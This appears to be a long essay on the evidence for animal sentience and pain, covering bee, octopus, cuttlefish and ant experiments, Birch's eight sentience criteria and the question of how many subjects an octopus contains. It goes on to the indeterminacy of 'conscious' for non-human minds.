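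The bees also seem to have used memory. They cannot tell how concentrated unscented sugar water is without tasting it, but they learned to go to the feeders they wanted. The average number of landings without feeding fell from 2.45 on a bee's first trip to 1.09 on its last. Comparing remembered feeders has to happen in the brain, not just in the nerves of the legs or mouth.

However, the heated phase always came second. By then the bees were more practiced, which might have strengthened their preference for the sweeter feeders even without heat. But practice would not explain why they avoided the hot feeders when all four held the same solution. The evidence that bees avoid the heat is therefore better than the evidence about how they balance it against sugar.

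Even a perfect demonstration that an animal makes trade-offs would not show whether it feels anything. Route-planning software also weighs tolls against travel time, and nobody thinks it feels anything. Gibbons and colleagues cite earlier work on trade-offs in a nematode worm, which has only about 300 neurons. Pain may well be how some animals make these trade-offs, but the experiments measure only the animals' choices.

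Some behavior that looks like a trade-off has another cause. Pulses that imitate a predator's attack have to be stronger to make cuttlefish flee when they are hungry, at a frequency of 3 Hz but not at 9 Hz. The cuttlefish may be weighing food against danger, but Schnell, Browning and colleagues point out in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs* that hunger could simply make them worse at detecting the threat, as it does in the nematode.

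### An octopus chooses a chamber

Another way to test whether an animal's state was good or bad is to see where it later chooses to spend time. In a place preference experiment, an animal is kept in one chamber while a treatment takes effect, and can later choose between that chamber and another. *"Bedside-to-Bench" Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain* explains that an increase in the time a rodent spends in the treatment chamber suggests the treatment was rewarding, and a decrease suggests it was aversive. A painkiller that isn't rewarding in itself should make the chamber attractive only to an animal that was in pain.

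The neurobiologist Robyn Crook used this method in 2021 with four groups of seven or eight Bock's pygmy octopuses. Each octopus explored a box with a spotted chamber at one end and a striped chamber at the other, and Crook noted which it preferred. The next day, she injected dilute acetic acid into one arm of some of the octopuses before they spent 20 minutes in their preferred chamber. When they could choose again more than five hours later, they avoided that chamber. Octopuses injected with only salt water did not change their preference.

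A third group received acid and spent time in the preferred chamber. They then received lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and spent 20 minutes in the other chamber. These octopuses came to prefer the chamber they associated with lidocaine. Octopuses that received salt water and then lidocaine did not, so the drug does not seem pleasant in itself.

After the acid injection, the octopuses also groomed the injected spot with their beaks for the full 20 minutes and stripped away a little skin, which octopuses in other studies had not done after pinches or cuts. In recordings from dissected octopuses, the nerves between the arm and the brain remained active for more than half an hour after an injection of acid, and lidocaine quickly stopped this activity.

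Schnell and colleagues point out that the experiment had no control group that received acid and then salt water instead of lidocaine. The box had only two end chambers, so an octopus that had learned to avoid the one where its arm stung would probably have spent more time in the other, even if lidocaine had given it no relief. The evidence that octopuses avoid the place where they were injured is convincing, but it would take another experiment to show that they value relief.

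*Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish* (2022) provides partial support. It found that cuttlefish also groomed a spot injected with acid, and that lidocaine prevented the grooming. This confirms that the drug works in a related animal, but not that a cuttlefish would seek it out.

*Identification of molecular nociceptors in Octopus vulgaris* (2026) notes that a severed octopus arm will pull away from acid. But grooming and hiding an injured arm seem to involve the central brain, and choosing a chamber hours later certainly does.

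But an animal might learn from a harmful event without feeling it. Its brain could attach a negative value to the spotted walls and steer the animal away from them. Place preference shows that this value lasts and affects later choices, which a reflex could not explain. Like a trade-off, though, it doesn't show whether the animal feels that value.

*Designing Brains for Pain* uses the effects of brain surgery to argue that octopuses feel no pain. An octopus without its inferior frontal system, a region involved in learning by touch, still swims away from harmful stimuli and can still learn from shocks in visual tasks. If pain caused all these responses, several separate regions would each have to produce it, and the paper argues that the known circuits in those regions are unsuitable. But octopuses could feel pain even if some of their responses to harm don't involve it. Escape could be a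 reflex while learning depends on pain. Pain might also arise in a part of the brain the surgeons left intact, or from several parts acting together.

### Tasks that people fail without awareness

A more informative test would use a task that humans can do only when they are aware of something. Gutfreund discusses one that Ben-Haim and colleagues gave to rhesus monkeys in 2021. A square flashed on one side of a screen, and then a target appeared on the other. When the square lasted 400 milliseconds, the monkeys learned to look to the opposite side and found the target faster. When it lasted 17 milliseconds, it drew their gaze the wrong way and slowed them down. Humans showed the same pattern, and they reported seeing the square only when it helped them.

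Gutfreund considers the argument circular because it assumes that an animal that responds like a human also has similar feelings. He thinks the results are equally consistent with learning without awareness. He concludes that science will never be able to determine which animals are conscious.

That conclusion seems too strong. Two explanations can both be consistent with a result even if one makes it more likely. In humans, performance on this task reverses when awareness disappears, so a monkey's success is some evidence that it was aware. But this inference depends on monkeys doing the task roughly as we do, which is plausible because their brains are so similar to ours. A bee might pass in some other way that doesn't require awareness.

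Schnell and colleagues similarly give extra weight to forms of learning that seem linked to awareness in people, such as connecting two events separated by a gap in time or reversing a rule after the rewards change. Cuttlefish and octopuses have both learned reversals. An animal's ability to learn from experience is weaker evidence on its own, because humans can learn some simpler associations unconsciously.

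### Injured ants and honeybees

In the newest insect experiment, *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026) tested how black garden ants respond to heat long after an injury. They amputated or burned the foot of one middle leg in some ants and handled others without injuring them. They then put the ants on a plate that slowly got hotter. A separate test had shown that uninjured ants like 32 °C and avoid 38 °C.

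Four days after the procedure, ants with an amputated foot began to speed up at 36 °C, compared with 38 °C for uninjured ants. Both the amputated and the burned ants began to spend more time moving at 38 °C, compared with 40 °C for uninjured ants. These lower thresholds are consistent with allodynia, the term used in people for a painful response to something normally harmless. The results for burned ants were less consistent, since they did not speed up until 40 °C, and there was only limited evidence that injury made ants react more intensely to heat that was already harmful. Each group contained between 70 and 100 ants.

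Earlier research on fruit flies suggests how this might work. After losing a leg, flies tried to escape from a 38 °C surface that had not bothered them before, and they still did so three weeks later. The injury had killed nerve cells that normally restrain the escape response. Flies without heads could not complete the escape, so the brain played some part in it. Losing this restraint is enough to explain why the flies became more sensitive, whether or not they felt anything. Mammals can also become oversensitive in this way after nerve damage, but the similarity is in how the nervous system processes harm, which we already know can happen without feeling.

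*In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* (2017) reports a negative result. Injured bees that could choose between plain sugar water and sugar water with morphine did not shift their preference towards the morphine. This would be good evidence against pain if we knew that morphine relieved pain in bees. But morphine also did not reduce the attention that shore crabs gave to a leg injected with acid, so it may not work as a painkiller in these animals.

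The honeybee paper also noted that nobody had yet reported prolonged grooming of an injured body part in bees. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues, 2024) has since shown that bumblebees groom an antenna after a hot probe touches it. Much of the insect evidence still comes from a few species, especially fruit flies. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects* (2026) adds that few studies record behaviour and nerve activity together.

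### Eight criteria and what they add up to

With so many partial results, it is hard to judge an animal from any one of them. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, reviewed more than 300 studies for the British government, which drew on their findings when it extended its animal welfare law. Cephalopods include octopuses, cuttlefish, squid and nautiluses, and decapods include crabs, lobsters and shrimps. The review used eight criteria:

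1. The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors for harmful stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that integrate information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Anaesthetics, painkillers or similar substances in its own body change its response to harm.
5. It makes motivational trade-offs between harm and reward.
6. It protects injuries flexibly, for example by grooming or guarding them.
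7. It learns associations in ways that go beyond getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it.
8. It values anaesthetics or painkillers when injured.

Birch and colleagues rated their confidence that each group met each criterion. They counted high or very high confidence on seven criteria as very strong evidence of sentience, on five as strong evidence, and on three as substantial evidence.

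| Group | Criteria met with at least high confidence, 2021 | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Cuttlefish | 4 | Substantial |
| Squid | 4 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 3 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | Below substantial |
| Caridean shrimps | 2 | Below substantial |
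| Nautiluses | 1 | Below substantial |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | Below substantial |

Confidence that hermit crabs make trade-offs was rated only medium, despite Elwood's experiments. For true crabs it was rated low, but that rating now looks out of date because the 2024 experiment with shocks and light tested a true crab. Schnell and colleagues reduced confidence that octopuses value pain relief from high to medium because of the missing control. They count six criteria as met for octopuses in their discussion, but still give seven in their abstract. Under the 2021 scheme, meeting six would count as strong evidence rather than very strong evidence.

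A low score can reflect a lack of evidence rather than a failure to meet the criteria. In 2021, Birch and colleagues did not conclude with high confidence that any group failed any criterion. Scientists have studied octopuses far more than nautiluses, so the ranking partly reflects their interest. Birch and colleagues had also chosen animals that already seemed likely to be sentient, and they suspected jellyfish would clearly fail some of the criteria.

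Counting criteria can also exaggerate the evidence. Suppose again that a kind of creature has a prior probability of 0.3 of being conscious, and that each of five signs is twice as common in conscious creatures as in others. If the signs are independent, finding all five raises the probability to about 0.93. If all five result from one ability and always occur together, finding them raises it only to 0.46, the same as finding one. The actual criteria probably fall between these two cases. Nicola Clayton asks in her foreword to the review whether the two criteria that involve painkillers tend to be met together. An animal that can learn and integrate information flexibly might also meet several of the others through the same general intelligence.

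### Whether regions or connections matter

In insects, the relevant structure for the second criterion is the central complex, in the middle of the brain. It combines information about an insect's surroundings, position and movement, and helps to steer the animal. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued in 2016 that basic experience in vertebrates depends on the midbrain, which combines information about an animal's surroundings, body and needs to guide action. They proposed that the central complex and the structures connected to it do the same job in insects. Jonathan Birch relies on this comparison in arguing that insect sentience is a realistic possibility.

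The argument would explain how a bee could have experiences without a cortex, but it requires two assumptions. One is that the midbrain is enough for experience in vertebrates, which people who emphasise the cortex deny. The other is that any brain performing the same function has experience, even if it works differently from a vertebrate brain. Gutfreund includes Barron and Klein among those who conflate cognition with feeling, since a brain might combine all this information and steer the body without any experience.

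*The exploration of consciousness in insects* (2025) points out that chimpanzees have Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which humans use to produce and understand speech, yet chimpanzees do not speak. If the same brain region can do different things in close relatives, then finding an apparent counterpart of the midbrain in a bee is weak evidence that the bee has experiences, and failing to find a neocortex in a trout is weak evidence that the trout has none.

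Connections may be a better guide. Maldarelli and Güntürkün suggest that consciousness in mammals and birds may depend on a pattern of connections in which a few hubs link many specialised areas. The prefrontal cortex is such a hub in mammals, and the NCL is one in pigeons, though their internal structures differ. If they are right, the important question about the central complex is what it exchanges signals with. A region that combined vision with movement but had little contact with memory or with systems that register harm might steer an insect well without making anything feel bad. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* similarly asks whether a brain links information from the senses and the body to value, memory and the choice of action, but cautions that brains with the same pattern of connections do not necessarily have equivalent feelings.

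Shared abilities are a fairly good answer to the objection that an animal lacks a particular brain structure. Crows remember and report what they saw using a brain region without layers, so the absence of layers is a poor reason to deny an animal those abilities, or any experience that comes with them. But similar anatomy also gives us a reason to think that an ability comes with feeling. A rat that avoids a chamber where it was hurt probably does so by much the same means as we would, and in us those means involve pain. An octopus may avoid the chamber just as reliably by means that evolved separately, and we do not know whether the feeling comes with avoidance itself or with the way mammals achieve it. The same result should make us more confident that each animal feels pain, but the increase should be smaller for the octopus.

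## Octopuses, colonies and dividing minds: how many subjects there are

When acid in one arm hurts an octopus, we assume that a single subject, the octopus, feels the pain. But most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and some philosophers have asked whether an arm could have experiences of its own. If it could, one animal might contain several moral patients.

Bentham's rule that each should count for one, and nobody for more than one, does not specify where one subject ends and another begins. In practice we count bodies. *Counting subjects* (Gottlieb and Fischer, 2024) examines the "multitudes view" that normal adults of some nonhuman species contain more than one conscious subject. If this is true of octopuses, it may be a mistake to count each octopus as one. The arms would not have a higher moral status than a dog, but each octopus would contain more than one subject with a claim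 to moral consideration.

### Brain, arms and the links between them

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly as many as a dog. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (Carls-Diamante, 2022) gives 45 to 50 million for the central brain, 120 to 180 million for the two optic lobes behind the eyes, and 350 million for the arms. That is about 44 million per arm, nearly as many as in the central brain. Other counts give the brain a larger share. *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms* (Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale, 2024) reports that the arms' main nerve cords together hold four times as many neurons as the brain, whereas Carls-Diamante's figures imply that the arms hold at least seven times as many.

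Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the optic lobes and the arms. Carls-Diamante sees this as a sign that the arms process much of their own information. In *Multiple Longitudinal Tracts in the Cephalopod Arm Sensorimotor System*, Olson and Ragsdale (2026) describe the bundle between arm and brain as massive, but found evidence that some of its fibres only connect parts of the same arm. They compare the nerve cord in each arm to a spinal cord, and we don't usually suppose that a human spinal cord has experiences of its own.

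The arms also have links that bypass the brain, including a ring of nerve tissue that joins them at the base. *Mechanosensory signal transmission in the arms and the nerve ring* (2023) describes recordings from a preparation of only the arms and the ring. Touching one arm produced activity in the ring and in other arms, and the activity in the ring was weaker further from the touched arm. According to Scientific American's *How Octopus Arms Bypass the Brain*, biologists in Chicago have also traced nerve cords that run from each arm into the arm two places away. Robyn Crook, who was not involved in that work, said it was not yet clear whether these cords send signals over such distances.

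### What an arm can do alone

The suckers on a severed octopus arm go on grasping things for up to three hours. If someone pricks the arm with a needle, its skin flinches, and it pulls away and bends so that its suckers are likely to touch the needle. In *Control of octopus arm extension by a peripheral motor program*, Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues (2001) cut the connection between arm and brain, then triggered the arm to extend by touch or electric current. The movement was almost identical to a normal one, so the arm itself seems to contain the detailed instructions for extending, while the brain decides when to use them.

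The brain also seems to lack a point-by-point map of the body. When researchers stimulated its highest motor centres, several arms made the same movement, and the researchers could not get one chosen arm to move by itself. Carls-Diamante reports a proposal that the arm may have its own map, built from the order in which its suckers touch an object, and may store this information for minutes or even an hour.

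However, an octopus can direct a single arm. In *Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm*, Gutnick, Byrne and colleagues (2011) gave octopuses a three-compartment maze with a visual mark on the compartment to reach for. The animals learned to guide one arm to the marked compartment, which required combining what they saw with information about where the arm was.

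OIST's *Do octopuses' arms have a mind of their own?* describes a later experiment in which the octopuses could not see the arm at all. The Okinawa researchers used an opaque, Y-shaped maze in which the octopus could reach food on only one side. Five of six octopuses learned whether to push an arm left or right. Five of another six learned whether a rough or a smooth tube led to food, whichever side it was on. The octopuses could then solve the mazes with arms they had not used before. If each arm had been learning separately, a new arm would have had to start from the beginning. Tamar Gutnick, who led the work, concluded that an octopus has "one brain and eight very clever arms".

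Her experiments are strong evidence that an octopus's eight arms don't each learn and decide alone. They are weaker evidence about how many subjects of experience there are, because separate subjects can share information too. If one person explores a dark room and tells a friend where the door is, the friend can find it on the first try, even though they are two people.

### One subject, several, or something in between

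If Gutnick's description is right, the simplest reading is that an octopus is one subject with unusually capable limbs. Godfrey-Smith favours a less unified picture. He told Mindscape Podcast host Sean Carroll that an octopus resting on the sea floor seems to let its arms explore on their own, and then has to "pull itself together" to act as a whole animal, such as when it jets through the water. He compared this to a conductor working with jazz musicians, who sometimes go their own way. He thinks that an octopus's experience may be less centred than ours, or may have no centre at all, and that this is where our ability to imagine it starts to fail.

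Carls-Diamante suggests that each octopus arm might support its own field of consciousness, consisting of little more than a direct awareness of what the arm touches. She borrows a theory that conscious states help settle conflicts between systems that would move the same muscles in different ways. An octopus arm might need this more than a human arm does, because it can bend anywhere and in any direction. But the theory would only explain why experience might be useful to an arm. Octopuses also avoid some conflicts by much simpler means, such as a chemical in the skin that stops the suckers from gripping the animal's other arms.

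Carls-Diamante accepts that there is growing evidence for a single field in the intact octopus, and stops short of claiming that the animal is nine subjects. She suggests that the fields of the arms may merge into the brain's, in which case an arm might have a separate field only after it came off.

### The comparison with split brains

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum between the two halves of the cortex. In experiments, these patients can describe what appears on the right of their visual field and draw what appears on the left, but not the other way round. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues that each of them contains two subjects. Gottlieb and Fischer set out her argument in roughly these steps:

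1. People who have lost the use of one hemisphere are still conscious, so either hemisphere, with the rest of the body, is enough for experience.
2. In a split-brain patient, the contents of experiences within one hemisphere are available together for reasoning and action, but contents from different hemispheres are not.
3. Experiences belong to one perspective only if their contents are available together in this way.
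4. Each perspective has its own subject, so the patient contains two.

The third step is the most doubtful. Someone might see both sides of a screen in a single experience and still be unable to use them together in speech or action. Other philosophers think a second subject exists only while an experiment keeps the two halves apart, since patients seldom show the division in daily life.

For octopuses, the argument fails at the first step. We know that a person with one working hemisphere can be conscious because we have met such people, but we know of no conscious being that consists of one octopus arm. Gottlieb and Fischer think we would instead have to decide first what makes something a mind, then count the minds in an octopus, and then find out which of them are conscious. In earlier work, Carls-Diamante required only that a mind be able to coordinate sensation with movement. An arm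 can do that, but a good deal of unconscious machinery might be able to as well.

Even choices can draw on information that never becomes conscious. Gottlieb and Fischer describe a patient with neglect, a condition in which people fail to notice things on one side. She looked at drawings of two houses, one with flames on the side she did not notice, and consistently preferred the house that was not burning.

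In *Octopuses (Probably) Don't Have Nine Minds*, Gottlieb adds a case that more closely resembles the severed arm. People with a completely severed spinal cord feel nothing in their legs, but their legs still pull away from harmful stimuli. If we said that the leg feels a pain its owner does not, humans would contain extra subjects too, and octopuses would no longer be a special case. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that published the report, has also considered whether brains in general contain many conscious subsystems, and recommends not acting on that idea for now.

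Gottlieb puts the probability that octopuses normally contain up to nine subjects with welfare at 0.025, and the probability that they do so only in rare conditions, such as amputation, at 0.035. He gives a probability of up to 0.1 that a split-brain patient contains two subjects. The octopus figures are low partly because he assumes one subject per animal until there is good evidence of more. That assumption comes mainly from animals with centralised nervous systems, so it is least secure for the octopus. Even without it, counting an arm as a subject would require some positive sign that the arm has experiences, and neither reflexes nor skilful movement seems to be enough.

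### Why 1.4 subjects need not mean 1.4 times the weight

Suppose we are certain that an octopus contains at least one subject, and we give each of its eight arms a 5% chance of being another. The expected number of subjects is 1 + (8 × 0.05), or 1.4. With Gottlieb's 2.5% instead of 5%, it would be 1.2.

The expected number of subjects in an octopus is 1.4 whether or not the arms' chances of being subjects are independent. The arms are so alike that if one is a subject, the others probably are too, so there is roughly a 95% chance of one subject and a 5% chance of nine. If each arm instead had an independent 5% chance, there would be a 34% chance of at least one extra subject, and nine would be extremely unlikely.

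The weight an octopus's pain should get depends on how much each subject feels as well as on how many subjects there are. A 5% chance that the octopus is nine subjects rather than one makes the expected number 1.4, but that doesn't by itself justify giving its pain 1.4 times the weight it would get if we were sure the animal was one subject. Suppose an injury to one arm causes 10 units of pain if the octopus is a single subject. The table shows the expected pain if there is a 5% chance that it is nine.

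| What happens if there are nine subjects | Total pain in that case | Expected pain |
|---|---|---|
| All nine feel 10 units each | 90 | 14 |
| The brain's subject and the injured arm feel 10 each | 20 | 10.5 |
| The brain's subject feels 10 and each arm feels 1 | 18 | 10.4 |
| The nine divide the 10 units among them | 10 | 10 |
| The brain's subject feels 10 and the arms feel no pain | 10 | 10 |

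Only the first row gives 1.4 times the weight, and it is hard to see why that row would be true. Every arm, including the seven uninjured ones, would have to contain whatever produces the full pain. Gottlieb notes that Crook's experiments point to the central brain as the place where octopuses process harm, so a pain might be located in an arm without the arm itself feeling it. He also allows that subjects within one animal may differ in their welfare ranges, the distance between the best and the worst that each can fare.

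The fourth row shows why counting subjects and measuring welfare are separate tasks. Changing our minds about how many subjects an octopus contains doesn't mean we have discovered new activity in its nervous system. We may only have learned that the pain we already knew about is divided among nine subjects, each feeling a small part of it. The total would be the same, and someone who thinks one severe pain is worse than nine slight ones would say that things are better than we feared.

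According to Gottlieb, Godfrey-Smith thinks that even when an octopus temporarily divides into more than one subject, those subjects may share their feelings, so that a single pain belongs to more than one of them. Singer's principle of equal consideration does not determine whether a pain shared by two subjects counts once or twice. Counting it once seems right if the pain itself is what is bad, and counting it twice seems right if what matters is how each subject's life is going.

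### Colonies

An insect colony raises the opposite problem to the octopus, which is probably a subject as a whole but has parts whose status is doubtful. A single honeybee has a fairly good case for being a subject, but it is doubtful whether the colony is one. The colony does take in information and act on it. When a swarm needs a new home, scouts inspect possible sites and dance to recruit other scouts, until the swarm flies to one of them. By Carls-Diamante's low standard, such a swarm might have a mind.

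Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. If they are right, having a body made of thousands of separate bees would not disqualify a colony that had experiences. But we can explain how a swarm chooses a home by what individual bees do, without assuming that the swarm feels anything. And when we call a colony hungry, we may mean only that many of its bees are hungry.

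Counting a colony as a subject would barely change the total, since a hive of 20,000 bees would then contain 20,001 subjects. The extra subject would make a real difference to our decisions only if its welfare were far greater than a bee's, or if it could do badly while the bees did well. For example, a beekeeper who split a healthy hive in two might harm the colony without harming any bee.

### Minds that divide and merge

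Bees and octopuses keep the same parts for most of their lives, but Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss possible artificial beings that could divide or merge, which they call "fission-fusion monsters". They compare our moral intuitions to intuitive physics, which works well for throwing stones but fails for very small or very fast things. Our moral intuitions developed among humans, who vary within fairly narrow limits, so they may give unstable or contradictory answers about beings that divide or merge.

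In one of Schwitzgebel and Garza's examples, a being splits into five nearly identical beings, each of which remembers life before the split. Ten minutes later, one of the five is killed. This seems to them less tragic than the death of a unique being that never split, though they are unsure how to judge such cases.

Their reaction is understandable, but it may confuse the loss to the world with the loss to the one who dies. The world loses very little, because four others have the same memories and skills and can carry on the same friendships. The one who dies loses every year it would have lived. If it was looking forward to those years, the survival of the other four does not obviously make up for them, any more than an identical twin's survival would. On this view, the death is about as bad for the victim as it would be if the other four did not exist.

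Schwitzgebel and Garza also mention that if a being could have split into a thousand others, each with a thousand years to live, its death before splitting might be even more tragic than an ordinary death. So the ability to divide could make a death seem more or less serious, depending on whether the being has already divided.

### What needs repair

We have much the same reason to prevent suffering however many subjects there are. If a needle is hurting an octopus, we should take it out, whether the pain belongs to the animal, the arm or both. Singer writes in the Nautilus essay that the existence of another "center of consciousness" places moral demands on us, and this does not require each centre to have its own body. The number of subjects matters when we have to choose between helping an octopus and helping something else, but even then the amount of suffering matters more than how many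 subjects share it.

Rules that give everyone one share have more difficulty here. Suppose a hundred beings are dividing a hundred days' worth of fuel, and one of them splits into five just before the fuel is handed out. If each subject gets an equal share, that being gains almost four extra days' worth by splitting, and it could merge again afterwards and keep the extra fuel. We could prevent this by giving the five a single share between them, but if they never merge, each will soon be short of fuel through no fault of its own. A rule based on need handles both cases better. It would also give an octopus one meal, because it has one stomach, even though it might be nine subjects.

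Normally, the person who consents to something is the one who undergoes it. If Schechter is right about split-brain patients, the subject who controls speech might agree to an experiment that the other subject would refuse. Researchers could try asking each side separately, since the left hand can answer by drawing or pointing. A being that plans to divide might agree that one of its five successors, chosen by lot, will do a dangerous job. All five would remember agreeing, but only one would have to do the job. The agreement seems to carry some weight, as a promise does, but it would be harsh to treat it as final if that successor now refuses.

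A right to continued life assumes that the same subject exists over time. *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework* points out that if an animal's experiences are barely connected over time, we may doubt whether it is a single subject over time. Its pain at any moment would matter just as much, but it is less clear what it would lose by dying. When two beings merge, it is similarly unclear whether both survive or both die and a third replaces them. We might do better to ask what is lost. If the merged being keeps both sets of memories and continues both sets of plans, little seems to be lost, however many survivors we count.

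Some octopuses shed an arm to distract a predator, and the arm keeps moving for a long time. If Carls-Diamante is right, shedding the arm might create a new subject, or at least separate one that had been part of a larger field of consciousness. That subject would live for only a few hours and have no plans, so a right to continued life would be of little use to it. But if it could feel pain, we would still have a reason not to hurt it.

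## Whether "conscious" has a definite meaning for non-human minds

Whether a severed octopus arm can feel pain seems to be a matter of fact, even if nobody ever discovers the answer. Some philosophers doubt that there is always a fact to discover. They think someone could know everything that happens in the nervous system of an octopus or a crow and still find no answer to whether the animal is conscious, because nothing settles whether our word "conscious" applies to it.

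This would be a serious problem for anyone who bases moral status on consciousness. Better experiments can reduce our ignorance, but they cannot remove indeterminacy, where no fact settles the question.

### Roles and realisers

David Lewis imagined a hydraulic Martian with no neurons. When someone pinches his skin, small cavities in his feet fill with fluid. This makes him groan, writhe, lose focus on what he was doing, and try to stop the pinching. Lewis thought such a creature could be in pain, just as we can.

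Pain has a typical pattern of causes and effects, which philosophers call its role. Injury causes it, and it causes groaning, distraction and attempts to escape. They call the physical state that plays this role in a particular creature the realiser. In humans it is activity in nerve cells, and in the Martian it is swollen cavities.

The Martian is in pain if "pain" refers to the causal role, but not if it refers to the physical state that fills that role in humans. Lewis thought that our ordinary concept of pain is already the concept of a state with a certain causal role, so he did not find the Martian case very puzzling.

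Many materialists think Lewis was wrong about the concept. They hold what Chalmers named type-B materialism, the view that consciousness is a physical or functional property of the brain, but that nobody could work this out just by thinking about what the words mean. They think we can imagine a zombie without contradicting ourselves, though no zombie could exist. They often explain this by saying that we have two unconnected ways of thinking about the same thing. A woman with toothache thinks of her state as "this feeling", and a neuroscientist thinks of it as activity in certain cells. Similarly, people once thought about the morning star and the evening star without realising that both were Venus.

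### The higher priority principle

Jonathan Birch (2022) argues in *Materialism and the moral status of animals* that if type-B materialism is true, the moral status of many animals is indeterminate. He starts with a moral premise. Suppose doctors find that a patient they thought was permanently unconscious sometimes has experiences. Birch thinks her interests, such as getting enough food and water, should then receive higher priority.

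He generalises this into the higher priority principle, which holds that interests that register in a being's conscious experience deserve higher moral priority than the interests of a being that behaves similarly but is not conscious. A rat's interests register in its experience when an injury hurts. A Vulcan feels no pain, but its interests can register when it consciously endorses a project and sees it fail. Birch doubts that a creature whose only experience is of faint brightness would qualify.

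The principle is compatible with many moral theories. Someone who thinks unconscious beings have no interests can accept it, and so can someone who thinks they have interests that count for less. The extra priority might be absolute, or it might only multiply the weight of conscious beings' interests, so that many unconscious interests together could outweigh them. So when Birch calls a being's moral status indeterminate, he means it is indeterminate whether the being gets this extra priority. The being might still matter to some degree without it.

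For many animals, he thinks, the extra priority depends entirely on consciousness. The octopuses that avoided the chamber where they had received acid seem to have represented it as bad. But brains can apparently represent value unconsciously. Birch cites an experiment in which larger sums of money motivated people more than smaller ones, even when the amounts appeared too briefly for them to notice. The remaining question is therefore whether the octopus feels anything.

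### Two properties that coincide in humans

Birch expects that if the science of consciousness eventually succeeds, researchers will find at least two properties that each separate a person's conscious states, such as seeing a blue sky, from unconscious ones, such as digesting breakfast.

He calls the first one F, a functional property that a state has because of what it does. If the global workspace theory is right, a state has F when the brain broadcasts its information widely. The second property, N, is the neural mechanism that realises F in humans. It might involve certain neurons in the prefrontal cortex and a sudden burst of activity across many cortical regions. In humans, every state with F also has N.

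Some other animals probably have F without N. N seems to depend on the neocortex, so it may occur in all mammals but is unlikely to occur in birds, fish or octopuses. F could be much more widespread. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, a leading supporter of the workspace theory, has written that he would not be surprised to find a similar workspace in all mammals and probably in many birds and fish. The crows that reported faint signals may have F without N, since they have no neocortex.

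If crows have F but not N, whether they are conscious depends on which property "conscious" refers to. Our beliefs about a thing often help determine what our word for it refers to. For instance, the belief that platypuses are mammals that lay eggs helps connect the word "platypus" to the right animal. But type-B materialists think that many of our natural beliefs about consciousness are false, including the beliefs that it is not physical and that we grasp its whole nature from the inside. Birch thinks the remaining beliefs are too limited to determine whether "conscious" refers to F or N.

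We sometimes rely on experts instead. A patient with confused ideas about arthritis still refers to arthritis, because doctors know what it is. We can't do this with consciousness, since textbooks explain the word by referring readers back to their own experience. That leaves only our practice of applying the concept to our own states, which have both F and N.

The philosopher David Papineau therefore concludes that "conscious" does not refer to either one in particular. Block also thinks we cannot find out which of them is consciousness, but he assumes there is a fact about it, whereas Papineau thinks nothing could make it a fact.

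Birch combines Papineau's conclusion with the higher priority principle:

1. Interests that register in conscious experience deserve higher priority than those of a similar unconscious being.
2. For many birds, fish, crabs, insects and octopuses, whether interests register in this way depends on whether states that represent things as good or bad are conscious.
3. It is indeterminate whether "conscious" refers to N, which these animals lack, or to F, which many of them have.
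4. So for many of these animals, it is indeterminate whether their interests deserve the higher priority.

### Borderline cases

This differs from ordinary vagueness, such as the lack of an exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. "Conscious" may be vague in that way too, with no exact point at which consciousness began. The layered neocortex evolved gradually, so even if "conscious" referred only to N, some ancestor of the mammals would probably have been a borderline case.

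Geoffrey Lee (2012), in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*, questions the common intuition that consciousness cannot have borderline cases because there either is something it is like to be a creature or there isn't. He agrees that we cannot imagine from the inside what it would be like to be borderline conscious. But we cannot imagine being unconscious from the inside either, and that is clearly possible.

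Birch calls this kind of indeterminacy mild, because it probably affects few living species. All living mammals clearly have a neocortex, for example. The indeterminacy between F and N is radical, because it affects most of the animal kingdom. A crow might clearly have F and clearly lack N.

A treaty could have both problems. Suppose it gives one country all the land west of a river and another all the land to the east, but the negotiators have seen only the south, where the river has a single channel. A house on the muddy bank there is a borderline case. In the north, the river splits into two wide channels with a populated valley between them, and the treaty does not specify which channel is the border. A more accurate survey might help determine which country the house is in, but it would not help determine which country the valley belongs to.

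### "That sort of neighbourhood"

Peter Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, which Birch also describes. A man might sometimes say that a place is "that sort of neighbourhood". In his own city, every place he describes this way has little poverty and few guns. In another country, some places have little poverty but many guns. To find out whether they are "that sort", we could show them to him and see what he says. Even if we never do, there may be a fact about what he would say.

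Carruthers thinks we form the concept of consciousness by attending to our own experiences and thinking of them as "that sort of thing". To find out whether the concept applies to a crow's mental state, we would have to put a human in that state and ask them whether it applies. Carruthers argues that there is no fact about what the human would say. It is hard to see how the experiment could work, because someone with a crow's brain would not have the human concept, and someone with enough of a human brain to use the concept would not be in the crow's state.

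Nicholas Shea suggests avoiding this result by looking at the predictions we make with a concept. Suppose the man says, "It's that sort of neighbourhood, so someone will soon pick up the litter," and he is usually right. If low poverty explains why he is right and the scarcity of guns does not, he is probably referring to low poverty. We make similar predictions about consciousness. If I consciously see something, I can probably remember it later, and if I have experienced colours, I can probably imagine them. Perhaps F explains the success of these predictions better than N does.

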